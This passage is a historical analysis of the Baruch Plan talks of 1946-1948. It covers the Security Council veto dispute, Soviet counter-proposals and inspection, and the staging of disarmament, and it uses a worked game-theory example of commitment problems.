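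Leahy's proposal required someone to still have bombs for retaliation. The consultants had not planned an international stockpile, and under the finished system no country would legally own bombs. The threat would therefore have been strongest while the United States still had its own, which is also when a majority vote would have looked most like an American decision. Among the other senior officers, General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz supported them.

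Automatic penalties might also have reassured smaller countries, especially those with no Authority plant on their territory to seize, which would have depended on others to defend them. A promise made in advance has some value to such a country, because a government that breaks it loses credibility with its other allies. But Baruch didn't specify the punishments or the forces that would carry them out, which gave small countries much less to rely on. If the treaty had bound every member to cut off trade within a week, for example, they could have planned around that.

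Baruch's advisers had doubts about their own country too. Hancock spoke with Oppenheimer on 5 April and noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* the physicist's great faith that Americans would act quickly against a violator. Hancock was less sure. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and he doubted that the United States would have fought even with official proof. He called this "the crux of the issue". His doubt is a good reason to want governments to commit themselves beforehand, but also a reason to doubt that they would keep the commitment. Removing the veto would have removed one excuse for doing nothing, but the governments of the 1930s had failed to act even without that excuse.

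The veto mattered far more in the Authority's ordinary work. If a permanent member could have blocked an inspection, a survey or the refusal of a licence, the other governments might never have learned of a violation. Mexico's delegate proposed an amendment, printed with the UNAEC's first report (United Nations, 1946), stating that the rule of unanimity "shall have no relation to the work of the authority" and that no government could veto the Authority's performance of its duties under the treaty. The American memorandum of July had also left administrative decisions to the Authority alone. Baruch could have insisted only on keeping the veto out of this work and let the great powers decide how to punish one another, as the consultants had done.

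### What the clause cost

When Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied to Baruch on 19 June, his only direct response to the American proposal was to defend the veto. He did not object to punishment as such, since his own draft treaty required its members to pass laws against violators. But he said undermining the unanimity of the permanent members was incompatible with the interests of the United Nations, and in July he called it "wrong, and perhaps fatal".

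This position suited Gromyko because the American government had signed the Charter, with the veto in it, a year earlier. He could present himself as the Charter's defender without explaining what his government thought of foreign managers in Soviet plants. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission* infers from his speech that Soviet policymakers had not carefully studied even the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which had been public since March. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu quotes, thought that Baruch had let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason" and that Moscow took the clause as an attack on the whole postwar settlement. The Americans replied that countries would accept the exception freely and that it covered only atomic energy, but this did not persuade Gromyko.

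Some American officials had wanted to avoid the subject. That summer Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum*, advised Acheson to limit the talks to the functions of the Authority, calling it unwise "even to branch out to the enforcement problem now". Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, went further and blamed the deadlock on Baruch's inflexibility. The two men failed to settle their quarrel, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Truman dismissed Wallace on 20 September for his wider criticism of American policy towards the Soviet Union.

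Baruch had publicly announced his position on the veto as a matter of principle, and the president had publicly endorsed it. To give it up, he would have had to retreat in front of the Senate that had confirmed him. In the autumn he pressed for a decisive vote in the UNAEC. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes he was counting on and said he knew the British disagreed, though in the end they voted with Baruch.

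On 8 November Hancock and his colleague Franklin Lindsay discussed a milder course with Acheson. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Lindsay, 1946) describes an interim report that all the members might accept. It would have listed the points of agreement and set out the American and Soviet positions side by side, so that the Soviets would not have to reject the plan publicly and could more easily change their minds later. The December vote recorded the disagreement without a Soviet vote against, but it also committed the majority to Baruch's clause.

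Baruch resigned on 4 January 1947. Truman (1947), in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Byrnes had never thought abolishing the veto all-important, according to Time's *Atomic Diplomacy*, and Warren Austin, Baruch's successor, was expected to follow Byrnes.

Later that year, the Soviet Union proposed that the control body should make its own rules for inspection and decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu, following Bechhoefer, regards this as a missed chance to move the argument from the Security Council's veto to the inspectors' powers, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch for refusing to consider anything short of his original proposal, but Baruch had left by then, and his successors failed to find out which cases the Soviets had in mind.

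## What did the Soviet Union propose instead, and how did the talks end?

The treaty that Gromyko proposed on 19 June 1946 would have banned atomic weapons and left every mine, plant and reactor in national hands. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, needed only three pages and eight articles. Apart from the last, a formality about copies and languages, they provided that:

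- members would never use atomic weapons, would not make or store them, and would destroy all their finished and unfinished ones within three months of the treaty taking effect (Article 1);
- any breach would be a very grave international crime against humanity (Article 2);
- each member would pass laws within six months to punish violators severely (Article 3);
- the treaty would last indefinitely, and any country could join it (Articles 4 and 5);
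- it would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories had ratified it, including all five permanent members, and would then bind every country in the world, even those that had not signed (Articles 6 and 7).

Gromyko's convention provided no way to find a hidden bomb. Nobody would count a country's bombs beforehand or watch their destruction. If the United States had owned twelve, it could have destroyed ten, hidden two and claimed to have complied, and the Soviet government could have learned the truth only through its spies. The Soviet Union could just as easily have gone on building a bomb in secret. The penalties would not have helped much, because the most likely violator was a government, which was unlikely to prosecute itself. The deadlines were also odd, because the one for destroying bombs fell three months before the one for making it a crime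 to keep them.

On the same day Gromyko submitted a separate *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946). He wanted two committees under the UNAEC. One would organise the exchange of scientific information, and the other would draft the ban and then study how to enforce it, including by control and sanctions. The Soviet government therefore accepted some kind of control from the start, but it wanted the ban first and offered no details of what would follow.

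### Gromyko's rejection in July

Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, chaired a small subcommittee that met informally five times in early July, and his account is included in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946). All the members agreed that countries should at some point promise not to make or use atomic weapons. Gromyko wanted the promise immediately, while the majority wanted it in a treaty that also set up controls. Evatt said that a convention without controls would disarm only the United States for the time being.

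On 24 July Gromyko told a committee of all twelve members that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". In June he had only defended the veto, but he now attacked the Authority as well. He argued that the Security Council already had all the powers it needed to control atomic energy, and that the Authority would be almost independent of the Council if it decided for itself which cases to send there.

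Two days later the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, went through earlier bans on weapons, from an 1868 declaration against small explosive projectiles to the submarine rules of 1930, and said they had achieved very little. He expected an atomic ban to do no better, because a country that feared sudden annihilation would have a strong reason to strike first. Gromyko's preferred precedent was the ban on poison gas, which he cited in his preamble. But that ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, covered only the use of gas, and many countries kept stocks of it for retaliation. The Canadian delegate, General Andrew McNaughton, pointed out that fear of retaliation was what had kept countries from using outlawed weapons. Countries that obeyed Gromyko's convention would have had no atomic bombs to retaliate with.

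On 31 July several delegates pressed Gromyko to explain how he would make countries comply. He replied that people had exaggerated the importance of inspection, that inspection would violate state sovereignty, and that the only real guarantee was a sincere desire to cooperate. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico agreed about cooperation, but said it might be too late to punish anyone after a bomb had been used. He argued that a control system therefore had to catch violations during production.

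Ralph Harry of Australia asked how governments would destroy their bombs. Exploding them would waste valuable material, and breaking up only the casings and detonators would leave the fissile cores ready for new bombs. Gromyko called this a technical question that could wait. But his proposed convention had a serious gap, because it banned weapons but not fissile material. The United States could have complied fully and still kept Oak Ridge, Hanford and the material from its old bombs. It could then have rebuilt its bombs long before the Soviet Union could build its first.

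### What the scientists found

The same day, the committee asked the UNAEC's Scientific and Technical Committee, which had one scientist from each member country, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily in August and kept to technical questions. In their report, adopted unanimously on 26 September, they found no basis in the available facts "for supposing that effective control is not technologically feasible". They knew of nothing that ruled control out, but they did not recommend a system, and they left open whether governments would accept one. The Soviet scientist voted for the report with the reservation that most of its conclusions were hypothetical because the committee's information was limited and incomplete. This reservation was fair, since the Americans were still keeping much of what they knew secret.

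In October all twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union, agreed to study what safeguards each stage of production would need. By December the commission had concluded that inspectors could adequately guard known mines and refineries if they had free access and could do their own weighing and testing. For enrichment plants, large reactors and the plants that extracted plutonium, it wanted an international agency to appoint the managers. One important reason was that nobody could measure the material in these plants accurately enough.

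Suppose a plant produces 200 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure its output to within 5 per cent. Ten kilograms could disappear without showing up in the accounts, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six. Managers who worked in the plant every day would have a better chance of noticing a theft, because they could watch the process as well as check the totals.

The commission also judged it "almost impossible" to detect the secret manufacture of bombs themselves, and concluded that control had to stop countries from accumulating the material. Gromyko's convention made the mistake of banning the step that was hardest to detect while leaving the easier ones unrestricted. The commission kept Baruch's looser approach to mines, saying that the agency did not have to own them or the ore in the ground.

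### The vote of 30 December 1946

Baruch gave the UNAEC his draft findings and recommendations on 5 December, including the clause against the veto. Gromyko (1946) sent them to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, which arrived on 16 December. On 20 December the commission accepted the principles behind them, and the Soviet delegation then took no part in discussing the draft report. The Polish delegate argued that adopting any report would bring no benefit until the permanent members had agreed on the principles. But the commission had resolved to report by 31 December, when some of its members were due to change.

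On 14 December, the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on reducing armaments that called for a ban on atomic weapons and an international system of control and inspection. The Soviet government thus voted for inspection, which Gromyko had dismissed in July. But the resolution placed the system "within the framework of the Security Council" and did not settle whether the ban or the controls would come first.

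On 30 December, the UNAEC voted ten to none to adopt its report, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Many accounts wrongly say that the Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan in the Security Council that day. The UNAEC made its decisions by majority, and no member had a veto there. Since the report only made recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, Moscow lost very little by abstaining.

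### The Soviet offer of inspection

Gromyko rejected the report when the Security Council discussed it the following February. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he complained that eight months had been lost. He argued that a full system of control would take a long time to design even if the work went smoothly, so countries should ban the bomb immediately and continue the work afterwards. In March, soon after he attacked the plan as a threat to Soviet sovereignty, the Council returned the problem to the UNAEC.

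On 11 June 1947 the Soviet Union made its largest concession of the talks. It proposed an International Control Commission with its own international staff of inspectors, who could enter atomic plants, examine their records, weigh and analyse their materials, and demand explanations from governments. The UNAEC majority was by then turning the American proposals into a more detailed scheme, usually called the majority plan. The two compare as follows:

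| Subject | Soviet proposals of June 1947 | Majority plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | Countries own and run them | An international agency owns and runs them |
| Inspection | Periodic, with special inspections if there is suspicion of a violation | Continuous, with surveys by land and air to look for secret plants |
| Research | Countries are free to do peaceful research, and the control commission has laboratories of its own | Only the agency may study atomic weapons |
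| Authority over governments | The control commission makes recommendations | The agency's decisions bind national atomic bodies |
| Punishment | The Security Council decides, with the veto | The treaty fixes the penalties, with no veto |

This was a real shift, since less than a year earlier Gromyko had said that inspection would violate sovereignty. But the new proposals were much better suited to checking known plants than to finding secret ones. Inspectors could make a special visit if they suspected a violation, but without a right to search the country, they would often have had to rely on others for evidence. Periodic visits to known plants would also have faced the measurement problem the UNAEC had described the previous December.

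The Soviet Union still wanted a separate treaty banning the bomb, while the majority wanted international management. In September 1947 the UNAEC adopted its second report, which set out the agency's powers in detail, by ten votes to one. Poland abstained again, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. The third report, of May 1948, passed by nine votes to two, with Soviet Ukraine joining the Soviet Union in opposition. Ukraine had its own seat at the UN and had replaced Poland on the Security Council. In this last report the majority admitted that the talks had reached a stalemate.

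The Security Council took up both reports that June. Gromyko said there was no sense in setting up controls until countries had decided what the controls were for, which had to be a ban (UN Security Council, *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting*, 1948). When critics objected that a country might break the ban, he answered that the same was true of any treaty. But while a government can usually see that a trade agreement has been broken in time to respond, it might learn of a hidden atomic bomb only when somebody used it.

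On 22 June 1948 nine of the Security Council's eleven members voted for an American resolution approving the majority plan, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. Many accounts also call the vote held almost eighteen months earlier a veto, but it was not one. The Council then sent the three reports to the General Assembly, where the Soviet Union had no veto.

### Two treaties at once

The Assembly met in Paris that autumn. On 25 September the Soviet delegation proposed that the five permanent members cut their armed forces by a third within a year, and that the Assembly recommend a ban on atomic weapons and a control body under the Security Council. A week later Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, dropped the demand that the ban come first and proposed two treaties, one for the ban and one for control, which countries would sign and bring into force at the same time.

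This met part of the main American objection, but Vyshinsky did not offer the inspectors the wider powers that the majority wanted. The two treaties might also have been carried out at different speeds, because a government can start dismantling bombs on the day a treaty takes effect, while a new inspectorate must first hire and train staff and locate the plants.

On 4 November 1948 the Assembly voted 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions, to approve the majority plan as the necessary basis for effective control. The vote showed how isolated the Soviet bloc was, but the resolution was only a recommendation, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

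### After the Soviet test

The UNAEC met again in 1949 and made no progress. In July it decided there was no point in continuing until the five permanent members and Canada found some basis for agreement, and these six governments began private consultations in August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Wu mistakenly gives the date of the announcement as the date of the test.

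The United States could no longer offer to give up a monopoly, but both sides kept to their positions. At the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949), on 23 November, the American delegate John Hickerson defended the same plan. He now stressed that it treated everyone alike, since nuclear material would be removed from American and Soviet bombs at the same moment. Vladimir Clementis of Czechoslovakia replied that the end of the monopoly had changed the situation, and cited a newspaper report that the State Department was quietly re-examining its own atomic policy.

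Vyshinsky, by now foreign minister, had told an Assembly committee that the Soviet Union was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains. This was untrue, as the first Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion did not take place until 1965. Hickerson accepted the claim and said that the same explosives could destroy cities at any time, which was why the majority did not want individual nations to hold them.

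The Assembly asked the six governments to keep consulting. Wu dates the suspension of the talks to that November, but the private consultations continued until January 1950, when the Soviet delegate walked out because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat. On 11 January 1952 the Assembly dissolved the UNAEC and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which would deal with all kinds of weapons. The next day the Soviet delegation offered to accept inspection on a continuing basis, as the majority had long demanded, provided the inspectors did not interfere in countries' domestic affairs.

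## In what order would each side have given up its advantages?

Both governments said they wanted no country to have atomic bombs, but they disagreed about which of them should take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to international surveyors long before the United States gave up its bombs. Gromyko's convention would have required the United States to give up its bombs first.

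The Soviet government had already accepted stages in principle at the Moscow conference in December 1945, when it agreed that the new commission's work should proceed "by separate stages". Wu writes that it did so mainly in return for the commission's close tie to the Security Council. The phrase referred to the commission's work and did not specify what any country would hand over or when. But in his speech of June 1946, Baruch cited the resolution that contained the phrase as the authority for bringing the whole control system into effect in stages.

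### How the stages got into the plan

The consultants' first draft included almost nothing about the transition to international control, except that a survey of raw materials would have to come first. Bush, Conant and Groves wanted more. Bush pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. If control came into force in a single step, the Americans would lose their main military advantage while the Soviets kept theirs.

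Acheson saw the transition partly as a test. If a country showed bad faith in the first phase, the process would stop. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over other matters. Any of these might wreck the scheme halfway through, and he did not want the United States to have given up its lead by then. Groves wanted the most explicit schedule possible, to show Americans where they would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

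The consultants were unhappy about this. According to an account of their meeting quoted by Wu, they had no illusions about the Soviet Union but thought it bad tactics to write distrust of other countries into the plan. They had expected the stages to be worked out in the negotiations, where other governments could help shape them. In the end they wrote the section themselves because they assumed somebody else would if they refused. It was therefore written largely to reassure Americans, but Soviet officials could read it too.

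### From ore to bombs

Nobody defined the plan's stages beyond an outline left by the consultants, Acheson's committee and Baruch, although Atomic Archive describes the United States as offering to reduce its arsenal "by carefully defined stages". The table below puts that outline together. Its last column is an inference from what each side would have handed over by that point.

| Stage | What the United States gives | What the Soviet Union gives | Where a breakdown leaves them |
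|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | The scientific information needed to judge the proposals | Nothing beyond taking part | The United States keeps its bombs, plants and practical know-how. The Soviet Union may have saved some time on its own bomb. |
| The Authority starts work and takes control of ore | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge, and control of its own ore | The location and size of its ore deposits, access for surveyors, and control of its ore | The United States still has its bombs and plants, and now knows what ore the Soviet Union has. The Soviet Union knows more science but has lost a secret it cannot get back. |
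| The Authority takes over production | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the know-how to run such plants | Any plants it has built, and the right to build more | The United States has its bombs and large plants on its soil. The Soviet Union may have one of the Authority's plants to seize. |
| The Authority takes over work on explosives | Los Alamos, its bomb designs and, at a date set by the treaty, its bombs | Any weapons work, and the right to make bombs of its own | The two are close to equal, though the Americans have more experience. |

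During the talks, only the United States would have had to give anything away. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a reprint of his committee's covering letter, estimated that this might save as much as a year for a country that already had the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb within five years, but no appreciable time for a country working much more slowly.

To check that this first disclosure was modest, the consultants compared it with a classification from December 1945, in which seven senior scientists from the bomb project had sorted its secrets into three classes: those to publish at once, those to publish eventually, and those to keep until effective international control existed. The consultants found that UN negotiators would need nothing from the third class and only about a third of the second. Much of the other information they needed was already public.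 In August 1945 the American government had published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was made, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in translation.

The next stage was much harder for the Soviet Union. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separated the steps that had to come in a certain order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. It called control of raw materials "an essential prerequisite for all further progress", since an Authority that did not know where the uranium was could not tell whether anybody was secretly using it. Nearly everything else was negotiable, including the date on which the United States would stop making bombs. The largest early Soviet concession therefore had to come at the start, but the report did not fix when the largest American one would come.

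But Baruch proposed a survey of the whole world's uranium and thorium, and American mines would have come under the same control. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore go too far when they describe the first step as a survey of Soviet resources that the United States would not reciprocate. The consultants also thought that the Authority might need to keep accounts of output at the American production plants from its earliest days. Those accounts would have been valuable to Moscow, because the amount of fissile material produced could be used to estimate how many bombs the United States had. But the consultants mentioned such accounting only as a possibility, and Baruch did not include it in his speech.

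The Soviet Union would have made its first physical gains in the production stage, when the Authority began to build plants in other countries and people there learned to run them. If the system had collapsed at that point, the Soviet government could have seized any plant on its territory and, by Baruch's estimate, made a bomb in about a year. The Americans would still have been well ahead, with finished bombs and their old plants within reach.

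The consultants told American readers that if the effort collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This would plainly have been true during the first two stages. It would have become less true as the Authority spread plants and knowledge around the world, and false by the end if the plan had worked, because the strategic balance was meant to leave no country in a favourable position.

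### Moscow's two cards

In April 1946, within weeks of the report's publication, the journalist I. F. Stone wrote in *The Nation* that the Americans were asking for "an immediate quid for a distant quo".

*Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, reasonably asked why the United States should be free to go on making bombs in the meantime. Baruch's terms allowed this until the control system was working, so the complaint did not depend on any suspicion that the Americans would cheat. The delay would have hurt the Soviet Union far more than the United States. If the United States had made bombs throughout a three-year ore survey and the deal had then broken down, the Soviet Union would have faced a larger stockpile than when it signed, and the Americans would have known more about its uranium.

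Soviet officials made the same complaint for years. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the General Assembly in October 1946 that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. He also warned, in a passage quoted in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, that one side's atomic bombs might be met with the other side's, "and perhaps something else". A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand gives a later version of the Soviet case, that the plan "postponed everything essential" by making the end of the bomb depend on a series of slow and difficult conditions.

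The best-known criticism came from Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet. In a long letter to the president on 23 July 1946 about relations with the Soviet Union, he argued that Moscow had only "two cards which she can use in negotiating with us". These were American ignorance of how far Soviet scientists had got with atomic energy and of how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The United States had much stronger advantages, including a stock of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace complained that the Americans wanted to see both Soviet cards before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the passage from the historian Gregg Herken.

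Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, also asked Truman to imagine the positions reversed, with the Soviet Union holding the bomb and air bases within a thousand miles of the American coast. He wanted a treaty setting out "a definite sequence of events" for control, and he thought this was the most important single question between the two countries. Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report from that September, reported that he favoured seeking an agreement even though the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up.

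Truman had asked for Wallace's letter. In a note dated 17 September (Truman Library, 1946), he recalled telling his staff when it arrived that he had received "a great political document" from Wallace, and then passing it to Byrnes. The Commerce Department published the letter that month because it seemed likely to leak. Baruch was furious. The notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* record that on 2 October he told reporters Wallace's account of the Baruch Plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion".

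Baruch had some grounds for this, because Wallace had misdescribed the legal position. Baruch had said in June that the charter should fix either the stages or the means of moving from one to the next, so the treaty would have bound the United States to continue after it had seen what the survey showed about the Soviet Union. But Wallace was largely right about the risk. The treaty would have protected the Soviet Union only if the United States kept it, and nobody could have made the Americans go on if they had found a reason to stop after the survey.

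### The fear of disarming first

The American government, for its part, feared giving up its bombs too soon. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it (quoted by Wu from Truman's memoirs). In October Baruch promised that the United States would destroy its bombs if other countries joined a pact that made everyone safe from atomic war. He asked why "America alone" should "be asked to make sacrifices" by disarming as a gesture of goodwill.

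The gesture would have been very large. The large Soviet armies that worried Bush would still have been in Europe, and Soviet delegates themselves conceded that nobody could guarantee that an agreement on control would follow the one banning the bomb. The Americans could have rebuilt their bombs, but only after learning that they needed them.

Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the argument about order was a distraction. Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said that the basic issue was inspection. He suggested that Washington offer to discuss controls on all weapons if inspectors could freely visit military establishments and factories. He would have welcomed Soviet acceptance, and thought a refusal would show everyone that Moscow's proposals were insincere.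 A State Department specialist on eastern Europe agreed with Smith about inspection but warned that such a broad offer might obscure the issue.

Smith was right that an order of steps is useless if nobody can check that a country has taken them. But inspection could not settle what that order should be, because letting inspectors in was itself the first big step the Americans wanted from the Soviet Union.

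### A schedule that nobody wrote

The negotiators never decided when any step would happen. The American memoranda that followed Baruch's speech repeated that the charter should specify when atomic weapons would become illegal, but did not suggest a date or a condition. The Soviets asked when the bombs would be given up, and the majority answered that this would happen once the safeguards in operation "provided security for all participating States", but nobody defined that stage.

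It mattered a great deal who would decide when the next step could begin. The consultants had listed several possibilities, including a charter rule forbidding a step until a certain number of years had passed, and a requirement that the Authority certify it had satisfactory control of raw materials before moving on. A fixed number of years would have protected the Soviet Union against endless delay, but might have obliged the United States to disarm before the controls worked. Certification would have avoided that risk, but left the Soviet Union dependent on the judgement of officials from countries that mostly sided with Washington.

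The UNAEC chose something close to certification. In its first report, in December 1946, it recommended that the treaty contain a schedule of stages and that the commission itself determine when each stage was complete. Because the commission decided by majority, the Soviet Union could not have forced the United States to take the next step, while the United States could usually have found enough votes to delay it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in Baruch's stages, because the Americans would give up so little at first that they could abandon the process while losing little. Majority control over the timetable would have increased this advantage.

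In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment to the first report that called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The report had used the word "disposal", which meant taking the bombs apart and putting their fissile material to peaceful use. The American delegate said the real issue was who would control this material, and the Soviet delegate refused to discuss control separately from destruction. The committee could not agree on what "destruction" meant. Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose account Wu follows, thought that when to eliminate the bombs was perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two sides.

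The UNAEC's third report, in May 1948, repeated word for word the first report's passage on stages. The majority said that more detail would serve no purpose until governments had agreed on the basic principles of control. Deferring details is reasonable in most negotiations, but the details of the stages were what a Soviet official would have most wanted to know before accepting the principles. Moscow was no more flexible. A directive of November 1948, summarised by the Wilson Center, told the Soviet delegation that quotas for atomic production were useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons.

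### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

Even if both governments had sincerely preferred a completed agreement to an arms race, they might have been unable to reach one because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. A deal that both sides prefer fails because one cannot convince the other that it will keep the deal once its own position has improved. James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why governments fight wars that leave both worse off than a settlement would have. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced many such failures to large and rapid shifts in power.

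Either side might have broken a promise it had made sincerely. An American president could have meant it in 1946 when he promised to give up the bomb. But after the ore survey, the United States would have known much more about how many bombs the Soviet Union could make, and a later president or the Senate might have decided that the country no longer needed the deal. Similarly, a Soviet government that sincerely promised to admit inspectors would have had less reason to do so once the American bombs were gone. Business partners with this problem can go to court, but no court could have made either government keep its promise.

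An example with invented numbers shows how much trust each order would need. The leader is the country with the bomb, and the laggard is the country without it. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Value to a laggard that moves first | Value to a leader that moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides complete the deal | 10 | 10 |
| No deal, and an arms race | 4 | 7 |
| It makes its concession and the other side breaks its promise | −6 | −10 |

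The leader does better in an arms race because it starts ahead. It also has more to lose by disarming, since it would give up weapons it relies on.

Take the American order first, in which the laggard opens its territory and then waits for the leader to disarm. Let *p* be the laggard's estimate of the chance that the leader will complete the deal. The laggard should accept only if

10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) > 4,

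which simplifies to 16*p* > 10, or *p* > 62.5%. In the Soviet order, the leader disarms and then waits for the laggard to admit inspectors. The leader should accept only if

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 7,

which gives 20*p* > 17, or *p* > 85%.

Suppose each side puts the other's chance of keeping its word at 60%. If the laggard goes first, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, slightly worse than the 4 it gets from an arms race. If the leader goes first, it can expect 2, much worse than the 7 it gets from an arms race. Neither side would agree to go first, although both would be better off with a completed deal. Each can honestly say that its own proposal is reasonable and the other side's is too dangerous.

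The laggard refuses only narrowly. If a broken promise left it at −2 instead of −6, it would need only 50% trust and would accept. The consultants offered the assurance of a "favorable position" for the United States after a breakdown, but the stronger that position was, the worse a breakdown would be for the Soviet Union, and the more trust Moscow would need before it signed. American officials had to persuade Congress that the country would be safe if the deal collapsed, and the same arguments made the deal less attractive to Moscow.

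### Smaller steps

One remedy is to exchange small concessions. The Soviet Union might have opened one mining district to surveyors while the United States let inspectors weigh the output of one plant at Oak Ridge, with neither side going further until the other had done its part.

To see why this helps, divide the deal in the example into four equal steps. In each step one side makes a quarter of its concession and the other then responds with a quarter of its own. A laggard that goes first and meets a broken promise straight away now loses only a quarter as much. It falls from 4 to 1.5, not to −6, so it should take the first step if

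10*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 4,

or if *p* is above about 29%. For a leader that goes first, the same calculation lowers the threshold from 85% to about 59%. At 60% trust, either side would now be willing to start.

The thresholds rise again later because fewer benefits remain, while the loss from a broken promise at each step stays the same. They rest on the cautious assumption that an untrustworthy partner will break its word at the next step.

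| Step | Trust a laggard needs to go first | Trust a leader needs to go first | Trust if the partner has kept every promise so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 59% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 65% | 67% |
| 3 | 45% | 74% | 75% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 85% | 86% |

The last column shows how trust might grow if, out of 100 possible partners, 60 are honest and 40 plan to cheat, ten at each step. A partner that keeps its first promise cannot be one of the first ten cheats, so the chance that it is honest rises to 60 in 90, or 67%. After three kept promises, the chance is 60 in 70, or 86%. In this example, trust grows just fast enough for the leader to go first at every step.

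This was roughly the idea in the Agreed Declaration, which said that each completed stage would build the confidence needed for the next. But the American stages were too lopsided to build that confidence. By the end of the ore survey, the Soviet Union would have made one of its most important concessions, while the United States would not have had to give up a single bomb. Moscow would have learned that the Americans would share scientific information, but very little about whether they would disarm.

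Small steps also have limits that better bargaining could not remove. The thresholds for the fourth step are the same as in the original all-or-nothing deal, because neither side can gain anything afterwards by behaving well. If all 40 cheats are patient enough to wait for that step, three kept promises are no evidence of honesty, so trust is still 60% and neither side should go first. Both sides can foresee this, which makes the earlier steps less attractive too.

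Real concessions also don't divide into equal parts. A country with the world's only 12 bombs still has a monopoly after giving up 11, so nearly all of the change comes with the last one. The steps also do little good if the country that is ahead can replace what it gives up, as *Pravda*'s question implied. If the United States had dismantled two bombs a month while making two more, the Soviet Union would have been trading real information for nothing, so the exchange would have had to begin with a halt to production. Each side would also have needed a way to verify the other's steps, and the United States could not easily prove that its stockpile was shrinking while it kept the size secret.

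If talks collapse, a country can restart a reactor or build more bombs, but it cannot make its rival forget where the uranium is or how a separation plant works. Both the United States and the Soviet Union faced this risk, although the Americans would still have had their bombs.

Finally, the example assumes that both sides want the deal. If the laggard values having its own bomb at 11, it will refuse an agreement worth 10, whatever the order of steps, even if it is certain that the leader will keep every promise.

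## Why did uranium surveys and foreign ownership threaten Soviet sovereignty?

Every route to a bomb starts with uranium, so the Authority would first have needed control of the Soviet Union's ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* relied so heavily on control of ore that it planned no other large-scale inspection. It also argued that the sooner the Authority controlled the ore, the better its chances of avoiding more burdensome inspection later.

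The surveys would never have ended, because the Authority would have kept looking for new deposits and for ways to extract uranium from poorer rock. The consultants hoped that what geologists already knew would limit access from the start, and that surveyors would need less of it as they ruled regions out. But they wanted the Authority to keep the right to return to any region if scientific knowledge changed. Contrary to their hopes, it changed in ways that would have justified more surveys. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and companies later extracted it from shale, phosphate rock and the waste from gold mines.

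Foreign geologists would have travelled through Central Asia, the Urals and Siberia with radiation detectors, taking samples and sending their findings abroad. Where they found useful ore, foreigners would have run or supervised the mine and also run the refinery. Under the majority plan, aircraft would also have photographed parts of the country. The UNAEC majority set some limits, such as requiring warrants for certain searches, but an agency with grounds for suspicion could still have looked almost anywhere.

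The Soviet Union was meanwhile becoming more closed. In September 1948 it barred foreign diplomats from large areas and made them give notice before travelling more than 50 kilometres from Moscow.

### Who had the uranium

When Baruch made his offer, the Soviet Union was very short of uranium. Most of its known deposits were in the mountains of Central Asia, where miners in 1945 still used pack animals to carry the ore. That year a Soviet search team found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, later said this uranium had saved him about a year.

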